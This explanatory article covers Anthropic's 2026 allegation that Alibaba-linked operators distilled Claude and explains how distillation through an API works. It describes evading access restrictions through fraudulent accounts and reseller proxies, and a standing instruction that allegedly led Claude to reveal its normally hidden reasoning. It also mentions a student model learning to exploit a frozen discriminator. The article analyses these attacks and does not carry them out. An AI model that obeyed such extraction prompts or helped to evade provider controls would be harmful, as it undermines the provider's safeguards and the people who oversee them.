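# Anthropic's 2026 allegation that Alibaba extracted Claude's capabilities, and how distillation through an API works

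## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

In a letter dated 10 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models and train rival models on them. Anthropic addressed the letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the US Senate Banking Committee. The accusation became public on 24 June, when Reuters described the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The technique at issue is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

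Claude is a family of large language models, programs that write text and computer code and can operate other software. Anthropic sells it in several grades, from the small Haiku up to Fable, but does not offer a further class, Mythos, to the general public. Qwen is the name of an AI lab inside Alibaba and of the models it builds, which compete with Claude.

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason. An engineer on Alibaba's Qwen team who wanted Claude's answers in bulk would therefore have needed an intermediary, or an account that hid who the customer was. So part of the complaint is about access, and would stand even if nobody had trained a model on the answers.

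### How developers train a model and sell access to it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the mathematics problems in one of its training sets average 122 tokens each. A model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its parameters, usually many billions of numbers adjusted during training, determine those probabilities.

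Anthropic and most of its American rivals keep the parameters of their best models on servers they control and sell access through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. An exchange is one request and its response, and Anthropic measures the size of a campaign by the number of exchanges. An exchange may be a one-line question and a one-line reply, or a long file of code and pages of work on it, so the count gives only a rough idea of how much text a customer obtained.

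A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train the resulting base model further, and two kinds of further training matter here. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to produce similar answers. The example answers can come from human experts, an earlier model of the developer's own, or another company's model.

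Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy. The model tries a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that score well. DeepSeek's rule for mathematics is about as simple as such a rule can be: 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, 0 if it does not. Its model produces a group of attempts at the same question, and the training program then compares each attempt with the group:

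advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose one of four attempts is correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all four attempts fail, none scores better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason a developer might want worked examples from a stronger model before starting this training. A stronger model can also grade the attempts, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

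Developers alternate the two methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the sequence DeepSeek used for R1, its model for mathematics, coding and similar problems. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on reasoning samples from an experimental predecessor of R1, then applied reinforcement learning at scale. It next fine-tuned the model on roughly 800,000 selected samples, about three quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed the same recipe, according to the textbook. Alibaba therefore knew how to train a reasoning model long before the months that Anthropic's letter covers, and the practical issue is what Claude's answers would have added.

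Models trained this way write at length before they answer, trying an approach, checking it, and dropping it for another. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It is good training material because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself, so providers often hide or summarize it. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents this change as a defence against copying.

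### What distillation takes

The two models in distillation are usually called the teacher and the student. The student's developer sends many requests to the teacher, stores the replies, and trains the student on the pairs through supervised fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, describes the method as a cheap way to move skills from a large, compute-intensive model to a smaller one with little loss of performance.

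Distillation through an API does not give the student's developer the teacher's code or parameters, which stay unchanged on the provider's servers. Training adjusts the student's own parameters so that its answers come to resemble the teacher's. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, says the alleged extraction used fake accounts and innocuous-looking requests, not stolen servers or smuggled chips. American officials and executives often call the practice theft, a word that fits some parts of the story better than others. Anthropic says the account networks rely on stolen payment cards and login credentials, which would be theft in the ordinary sense. The word fits less well for Claude's visible answers, which any paying customer receives. Hidden reasoning traces fall somewhere in between, because Anthropic withholds them from everyone and alleges that Chinese labs found ways to extract them.

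Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation in general. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic points out. Anthropic condemns what it calls "illicit distillation", an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to reproduce a model's capabilities in another model without authorization. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. The terms "illicit" and "adversarial" both come from the companies whose models are being distilled, and "illicit" suggests illegality, which no court has yet found in Alibaba's case.

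The covert part usually depends on a proxy service, a reseller that passes customers' requests to a model through its own accounts. Anthropic says Chinese labs generally reach Claude this way. It described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some resellers also keep copies of the exchanges and sell them, so a lab can acquire Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. The provider can therefore learn little from the name on an account about who is asking. Attribution, the finding that particular accounts or traffic belong to a particular organization, has to be inferred from technical traces.

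An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. Users had downloaded R1, an open-weight model, 10.9 million times from the platform Hugging Face by September 2025. Alibaba has also published many of its Qwen models this way. Everyone who downloads an open-weight student also gets whatever it learned from its teacher, and neither the student's developer nor the teacher's can withdraw the downloaded copies.

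### From DeepSeek to Alibaba

The public dispute over Chinese distillation of American models began with R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 appeared to rival OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at a small fraction of the usual reported cost. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reported OpenAI's statement on 29 January that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" based its work on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that it had seen some evidence of distillation by groups in China and was reviewing it. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) noted that such use would breach OpenAI's terms of service. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence", and that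 Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly tied to DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

DeepSeek's published answer came eight months later, when *Nature* printed the peer-reviewed paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) on 17 September 2025. In exchanges with the referees, published with the paper, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that its base model, trained on the web like most others, would have taken in any AI-generated text already there.

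Outside experts found this fairly persuasive. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but he took other labs' replications as a sign that DeepSeek's recipe probably worked without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek could still have used such examples without needing them, and it did not publish its training data.

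In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In September 2026 three US agencies listed R1 among the models that DeepSeek had trained with distilled American outputs. That contradicts the 2025 denial, unless the agencies meant later versions of R1.

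By then the dispute had widened well beyond one company. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. In a memo of 23 April, the White House made a similar accusation against mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to Anthropic's letter of 10 June, the campaign it attributes to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June. The Reuters report followed on 24 June. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according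 to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. In a threat report two days later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, compared with 28.8 million in the letter.

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and it had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times a day later. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and attributed the accusation to anxiety about American technological dominance. SenseTime later appeared in Anthropic's September report as one of the seven labs. Tian is correct about the technique, and Anthropic agrees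 with him, but his remark does not address the charges of false accounts and evaded restrictions.

### What is in dispute

Much of the evidence consists of Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It is unclear whether the traffic came from Alibaba or from resellers who had Alibaba among their customers. If Alibaba's engineers did collect the exchanges, it is also unclear whether they trained Qwen on them, and with what result. That result would be measured as the capability gain, which is how much better a student model performs because it was trained on a teacher model's outputs. The gain is hard to measure from outside, even for Just Security, whose article argues for sanctions and would be more persuasive with a large figure.

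A provider can limit how much its models reveal or check its customers' identities more closely, but both measures burden honest customers, and it is uncertain how well either would stop a determined lab that uses a network of resellers. The law is also unsettled. Breaching a company's terms of service is far less serious than committing a crime, and American developers' complaints are awkward because authors, artists and news organizations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

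The dispute also raises the question of what governments should do if Anthropic is right that distillation lets Chinese labs make up for the advanced chips that American export controls deny them. There is also a commercial problem, which would remain even if every lab involved were American. Developers spend billions of dollars training their strongest models and hope to earn the money back by selling answers. If a competitor can use those answers to train a rival model, it is unclear how long the developer's lead will last.

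## How a model is trained on another model's answers

Distillation began as a way for developers to make their own models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean of Google named the method in their 2015 paper *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which built on research by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

Their central observation was that even the tiny probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that classifies photographs assigns a probability to every label. Shown a picture of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, because a car looks more like a truck than like a vegetable. The label "BMW" alone doesn't contain this information. In one experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train the student. After they adjusted a single parameter that had made the answer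 "3" too improbable, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model makes the same kind of choice, with tokens in place of labels. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

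p(i) = exp(v(i) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(v(j) ÷ T)

Here p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, v(i) is its score for that token, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, normally 1. The same formula gives the student's probability, q(i), from the student's scores. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so less likely tokens count for more in training. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2.

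Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For distillation it is

loss = −T² × Σ p(i) × log q(i)

The term −log q(i) is large when the student gives token i a low probability, and p(i) weights it by the teacher's probability for that token. Softening the probabilities shrinks the corrections to the student by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² restores them. Where the right answers were known, Hinton and colleagues added a second term that falls as the student's probability for the right answer rises, and they usually gave it a much lower weight. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

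At that temperature the loss splits into two parts, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, set out:

−Σ p(i) × log q(i) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(i) × log(p(i) ÷ q(i)), which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when the two match. Training the student does not change H(p), so reducing the loss means reducing the divergence.

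Take a single token. The text so far is "Take the tablets with", and only three continuations are possible: "food", "water" and "milk". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the student 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 ≈ 0.184 nats

The teacher's entropy is 0.802 nats, so the total loss is 0.986. Training shifts each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities. The score for "food" goes up by 0.3 units, "water" goes down by 0.2 and "milk" by 0.1. The developer sets the size of a unit. Training makes the same kind of correction at every position in every training text. It changes the scores by changing the student's parameters, so each correction also affects what the student writes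 elsewhere.

### What changes when the API returns only text

A customer of a closed model sees the word "food" but not the 0.7 probability the model gave it. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, described how OpenAI had released less with each generation. Anyone could run GPT-2 and see all its probabilities. An early interface to GPT-3 returned the probability of each token it generated, and the chat interface to GPT-4 returned only the response. Even if a provider published every probability, a rival would have trouble applying the formula above, because it compares probabilities token by token and different companies' models often split text into different tokens.

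The solution came from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, proposed matching the teacher's distribution over whole answers instead of single tokens:

loss = −Σ P(y given x) × log Q(y given x)

Here x is the prompt and y a complete answer. P and Q are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to that answer, each of which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. But the sum equals the average of −log Q over the answers the teacher would give, so a developer can estimate it from samples. The developer collects answers from the teacher, computes −log Q for each and trains the student to reduce the average. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with any set of example answers.

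The tablets example shows why this works. If the teacher's sampled answer is "food", fine-tuning treats "food" as certain and the other words as impossible, so it raises the score for "food" by 0.6 and lowers "water" by 0.4 and "milk" by 0.2. A sample of "water" raises "water" by 0.6 and lowers "food" by 0.4 and "milk" by 0.2. A sample of "milk" raises "milk" by 0.8 and lowers the other two by 0.4 each. Ten samples in the teacher's proportions would contain seven of "food", two of "water" and one of "milk". Averaged over those ten, "food" rises by 0.3, "water" falls by 0.2 and "milk" falls by 0.1, which is the same correction that the full probabilities gave. The average loss is also the same, at 0.986. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution that leads to the same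 objective.

The equality holds only if the samples follow the teacher's distribution. Kim and Rush mostly trained on one high-probability translation per sentence, which they found by a search procedure. In German-to-English translation, the top translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, but training on it worked well. They mentioned random sampling in a footnote, and it is closer to what a developer gets when buying answers through an API.

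Samples are also noisier than probabilities. Three of the ten samples above pushed the student away from "food", the teacher's favourite. Zhao and Zhu analysed the student's worst-case error after it sees n samples from a teacher with S possible prompts and A possible answers to each. With sampled answers alone, the error shrinks in proportion to √(S × A ÷ n). If every sample comes with its own probability, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to S × A ÷ n. With the teacher's full distribution, it shrinks in proportion to S ÷ n, which doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many samples if the student sees only the answers, but ten times as many if it sees the full distributions.

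These rates show how useful each kind of access is. They can't be used to predict how many exchanges a real lab needs, because the proofs treat every prompt as a separate case, while a language model applies what it learns from one prompt to others. Zhao and Zhu also found that the disadvantage nearly disappears when one answer from the teacher is almost certain, since a single sample then gives nearly all the information. This is true for much of a computer program or a mathematical proof, except at a few points where several continuations are plausible.

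### From prompts to a trained model

A developer starts by choosing prompts, which determine the abilities the student can acquire. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning sets have held on the order of a million prompts. He thinks finding the prompts is now often the hardest part of the work. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a public project on training data for reasoning models, used separate methods to filter candidate questions in mathematics, code and science, and removed duplicates. A lab that wants one particular skill sends many prompts that call for it. Anthropic says that many similar requests concentrated in a few valuable areas are a hallmark of what it calls a distillation attack.

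Collecting the answers mainly involves choosing a teacher model and getting enough answers from it. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But the newest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have had great trouble switching their recipes to the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches better.

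The developer then discards unwanted answers. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) compares several rules for doing so. One keeps an example only if the teacher's final answer matches a known correct one. Another keeps the questions the student gets wrong, so that training concentrates on its weaknesses. A third uses another model to judge whether the reasoning is coherent, correct and clear.

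Checking the final answer is easy, but it doesn't catch every bad example. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) noted that a teacher can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, especially in multiple-choice questions, where a guess often succeeds. The paper compared this check with selecting examples of sound reasoning by hand and found a trade-off, because a stricter filter leaves fewer examples to learn from.

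Filtering also changes what the student learns to match, because the loss measures the student's distance from only the part of the teacher's distribution that passed the filter. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student trains on answers that are more accurate than the teacher's overall output. This helps a developer who wants a capable model rather than a faithful copy.

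The next step is to fine-tune the student model on the remaining answers. *SODA* (2026) describes such fine-tuning as the standard way to distil models such as Claude and GPT-5, with the loss computed only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. In one academic experiment, reported in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a team at Microsoft Research collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts and went through them three times, in about 2,400 steps of 256 examples. The students included several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

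A competitive lab would train the student further after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The last method worked best. They explain this result using pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Distillation raised pass@k for large k, meaning that the student could solve more problems at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning then made those occasional successes frequent.

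The order matters because, with the group-based scoring that DeepSeek used, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a student model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If fine-tuning on worked solutions raises the success rate to one in twenty, 56% of the groups contain a success, and training can make progress.

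This last stage is also the one that a teacher's answers cannot replace. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert points out that the student must generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A lab that has collected Claude's answers still has to pay for that computing power.

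### Four uses of a teacher's output

Fine-tuning on final answers is the simplest use. The student is trained on the question and the finished reply, such as a translation, a code function or a summary. It learns the teacher's style along with the content, because the loss rewards matching the teacher's wording as much as its facts. When Chi and colleagues compared two ways of training on GPT-5-Chat's responses, the student that only imitated them shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower on quality. Lambert gives the same explanation for why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which is that a student trained to predict the teacher's text also learns the phrases that recur in it.

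A developer can also train a model on another model's reasoning traces along with its answers. The training method is the same, but the target text is much longer. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed response, and that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. An explanation written afterwards is a new text that may leave out the original trace's false starts or reach the same result by a different route, but it can still serve as a worked example.

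The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, scoring each against a list of criteria. This helps with work such as essays or research reports, where no program can check the answer, but it takes many requests. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes one such method as effective but expensive, because the developer must repeatedly ask a text-only teacher for scores. One short experiment at Thinking Machines Lab used about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each, or about 308,000 attempts in total. Having Claude grade each attempt would take about twice the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, and not all of those involved grading. Lambert therefore thinks DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or gathering data to start an internal model.

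Finally, a teacher can write new tasks. A reinforcement-learning task needs a problem and a way to check the result, such as a broken program with tests that a repaired version must pass. Tasks for software agents also need a training environment with files to read and tools to use. The student learns from its own attempts at these tasks and may never be shown the teacher's solutions. According to Anthropic, the two main aims of these campaigns are to generate tens of thousands of such tasks and to collect good responses for direct training.

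How many of these uses count as distillation depends on the definition. Lambert limits the technical sense to matching the teacher's probability distribution, which he says is impossible through an API, and prefers to call the rest synthetic data. He is right that an API customer cannot carry out the method as Hinton and colleagues described it. But training on a teacher's sampled answers or genuine reasoning traces aims to reduce the same divergence between student and teacher, using a noisier signal, so "sequence-level distillation" is a fair name for it. Using the teacher to grade answers or write tasks is not distillation even in this wider technical sense, because neither trains the student to give the teacher's answers.

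Anthropic uses the term for all four, so its figures count them together. An exchange where Claude solves a programming problem and one where it scores another model's essay out of ten each add one to the total, but only the first gives the student model an answer to imitate.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than bare answers

If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, training on the bare answer corrects the student model on only one or two tokens, and the model has to find its own procedure for getting from the question to that number. Many wrong procedures would also give 42. Training on a written solution corrects the model at every step and rules out most of those wrong procedures. It also teaches the model to write such steps itself, so it no longer has to produce the result in one go.

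Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They model the teacher as an unknown rule that writes one token after another, and ask how many examples a learner needs before it can predict the last token. If the examples show every step, a sufficient number is

(c ÷ ε) × (log(1 ÷ ε) + log(1 ÷ δ))

where ε is the error rate one is prepared to accept, δ the acceptable chance that learning fails, and c a constant that depends on the family of rules the teacher might be following. The length of the reasoning does not appear in the formula. If the examples show only the last token, the number can grow in direct proportion to the length, although for some families it grows more slowly or not at all. The theorem assumes a fixed rule from a family of limited complexity, which is much tidier than a large language model.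 Simulations in *CoT Information* (2025), also in a simplified setting, put the advantage at 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples.

Experiments with real models also show that reasoning traces help the student, but not on every task. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on a larger Qwen model's responses to 10,000 prompts, once with the full responses and once with the reasoning removed. The student solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems with the reasoning and 31.4% without it, but removing the reasoning did not lower its programming scores. Jiang's explanation is that a program already contains the reasoning that produced it. The value of traces to a lab, and the protection a provider gains by hiding them, therefore depend on what the lab is trying to copy.

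### Learning from the teacher's text or from corrections

A student model trained on a teacher's answers learns to continue only text that the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it predicts each token from the prompt and its own earlier tokens. An early mistake can lead it into an argument the teacher would never have begun, and it has seen no examples of how to recover. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe this as a mismatch between training and use in which early errors lead to later ones.

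Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from research on imitation learning. If the student errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's text, its total error over an answer of L steps can grow in proportion to ε × L², because it can err at any step and each mistake can spoil all the steps after it. Doubling the answer's length quadruples the bound, so the problem is more serious for long reasoning traces and for agents that take hundreds of actions.

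A model's policy is its way of choosing its next step. Training on text from another source, such as a fixed store of the teacher's answers, is off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates it. Thinking Machines Lab compares the off-policy method to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves, and ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won.

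To grade an answer the student has written, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token the student chose. In the tablets example, the student gave "water" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.2, so a student that writes "water" incurs a penalty of ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or 0.69. If it writes "food", it receives a credit of 0.56. Averaged over the student's choices, the penalty is 0.192 nats. This average is the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which swaps the teacher and student in the forward divergence used earlier. It penalizes the student for writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write, whereas the forward divergence penalizes it for failing to cover things the teacher might write.

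Plain text doesn't supply these numbers, because they are the teacher's probabilities for words that the student wrote. To get them, a developer normally has to run the teacher itself, so the teacher must be the developer's own model or an open-weight one. Labs do this routinely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combines them by training a single student to minimize its reverse divergence from all of them. This is distillation in the strict sense, and it takes place entirely within one company.

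Alibaba's Qwen team has also used on-policy distillation. In figures from its Qwen 3 report, quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, a model already trained on a teacher's text scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Starting from that model, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 hours.

A developer who can get only text from the teacher has to use a substitute, such as having the teacher grade whole answers, as described above, or continue a text that the student has begun. Chi and colleagues developed a method that needs no further requests to the teacher. They trained a second model, the discriminator, to give the teacher's stored answers higher scores than the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that scored well. The discriminator kept training as the student improved.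 When the researchers froze it, the student learned to exploit its weaknesses after around 300 steps and began producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's.

How much a lab loses by having to learn off-policy is less clear than the theory suggests. Many comparisons change several things at once, so Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the text and the direction of the divergence separately. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, the best on-policy students reached 72% accuracy and the best off-policy students 73%. The direction of the divergence mattered more. Students trained on the forward divergence scored 71% to 73% regardless of the text's source, while those trained on the reverse divergence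 ranged from 35% to 72%. On-policy text helped with harder versions of the arithmetic task, but that advantage did not reliably survive later reinforcement learning.

The students were small and came from the same family as their teachers, and Piskorz and colleagues could read all the teacher's probabilities, so the result may not carry over fully to a lab that sends requests to Claude. It does not contradict the Qwen figures, which measure what on-policy distillation adds to a student that has already learned from a teacher's text. But fine-tuning on a teacher's answers combines teacher-written text with the forward divergence, and that combination performed well in the Cambridge experiments. A lab can also fine-tune one of its own models on Claude's answers, then use that model, whose probabilities it can read in full, as an on-policy teacher for the next. Later models could then learn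 what the first model learned from Claude without training on Claude's text directly.

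## What Anthropic says Alibaba did

Anthropic has accused Alibaba twice, first in the June letter and then in its September threat report. The letter gave dates, two large numbers and a list of the abilities Alibaba allegedly sought. The report named the Claude models whose reasoning Alibaba allegedly collected and the Qwen models it allegedly trained on that reasoning. The report's count of exchanges was more than five times the letter's.

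### The letter of 10 June

The letter is publicly known only through press reports. Reuters and Bloomberg each saw a copy, and an Anthropic spokesperson declined to give specifics. Freifeld reports for Reuters that Anthropic sent it before a scheduled hearing on AI. It went to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees American export controls and sanctions. That role helps explain why Anthropic wrote to the committee. Eastland reports for Bloomberg in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models* that the letter also went to White House officials.

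Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, or about 1,150 per account for the whole period. An account active throughout would have made only about 26 requests a day. A programmer who uses Claude to edit code can exceed that in an hour, because the coding tool sends a new request each time the model reads a file or runs a command. Most of the accounts were probably active for less time and made more requests per day, since Anthropic bans those it detects, but even an account that lasted only a week would have averaged about 165 requests a day, which need not have looked unusual.

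The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* points out that the total number of exchanges exceeded the combined figure for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three labs that Anthropic accused in February. The number of accounts was close to February's 24,000 or so, but the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about two thirds more exchanges each than February's average of roughly 700. The three labs are start-ups, and Anthropic had not previously accused one of China's large technology groups.

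Press reports differ on how broad a claim Anthropic made. Quartz quotes the letter as calling the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". Bloomberg describes it as the biggest attempt so far by a Chinese company to exploit the work of top American labs, and The Next Web calls it the largest campaign yet against a US AI company. Anthropic's own records could support only the narrower wording that Quartz quotes, because Anthropic cannot count the traffic on OpenAI's or Google's servers.

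The letter said the campaign sought to copy agentic reasoning, software engineering and the completion of long-horizon tasks, according to Quartz, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Agentic reasoning means working out which actions to take, and with which tools, to reach a goal. A long-horizon task needs many such actions in a row, such as finding a fault in a large program, repairing it and testing the repair. The three abilities overlap heavily, and businesses pay for all of them. Anthropic said Moonshot and MiniMax had sought similar abilities, and Eastland reports that the letter itself compared the campaign with those earlier ones.

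Anthropic's letter told the senators that the campaign took place after the White House's April memo on distillation, in defiance of the administration's warning. But by the letter's own dates, the campaign started on 22 April, the day before the memo came out, so Alibaba cannot have begun it in defiance of the warning. Quartz's version of the charge is fairer. It says that Alibaba carried on after the warning, which by Anthropic's dates it did for six weeks.

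The letter also mentioned that the US Defense Department had just put Alibaba on a list of companies that allegedly support China's armed forces. The department added Alibaba on 8 June, two days before the date on the letter. Alibaba denies any military affiliation and has sued to have its name removed. The listing gave the complaint more political weight in Washington, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that anyone at Alibaba copied Claude.

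Freifeld reports that Anthropic also said in the letter that distillation helps China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Mythos Preview is not on general sale, and Anthropic said in September that it had observed no attempts to distil it. The claim must therefore concern an indirect route, in which a lab learns from the Claude models that are on sale and builds on what it has learned.

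This route is plausible, because filtering and reinforcement learning can make a student model better than its teacher at some tasks. Anthropic's September report adds that gains in general reasoning spread to subjects the collected exchanges barely cover, including dangerous work in biology and computer security. Anthropic cites its own research for this claim but gives no figures. Press accounts of the letter don't indicate how much closer the campaign brought Alibaba to Mythos Preview, or how Anthropic would measure the gap.

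Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg. Its shares fell as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong on 25 June, the day after the news broke.

### The September account

The threat report of 10 September covers misuse of Claude that Anthropic says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the report concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, and the distillation cases come at the end. Anthropic numbers each group it investigates with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The Alibaba case is GTG-16005, and its heading names Qwen and Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba unit that develops the Qwen models.

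According to the report, the campaign targeted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus is the grade below Fable, which would have been unavailable for part of the campaign anyway. On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos on security grounds. Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide, and they were still off when Eastland wrote on 25 June.

Alibaba's software allegedly added a standing instruction to every request, which led Claude to write out its reasoning in the visible reply. Alibaba then allegedly saved the replies and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic says Alibaba used these examples to help train its Qwen models, and names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as the versions that benefited. None of the press accounts of the June letter mentions a particular Qwen model.

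If this description is right, the central part of the campaign was distillation in a fairly strict sense. Anthropic calls the collected text Claude's reasoning traces, but does not say how closely it matched Claude's normally hidden reasoning.

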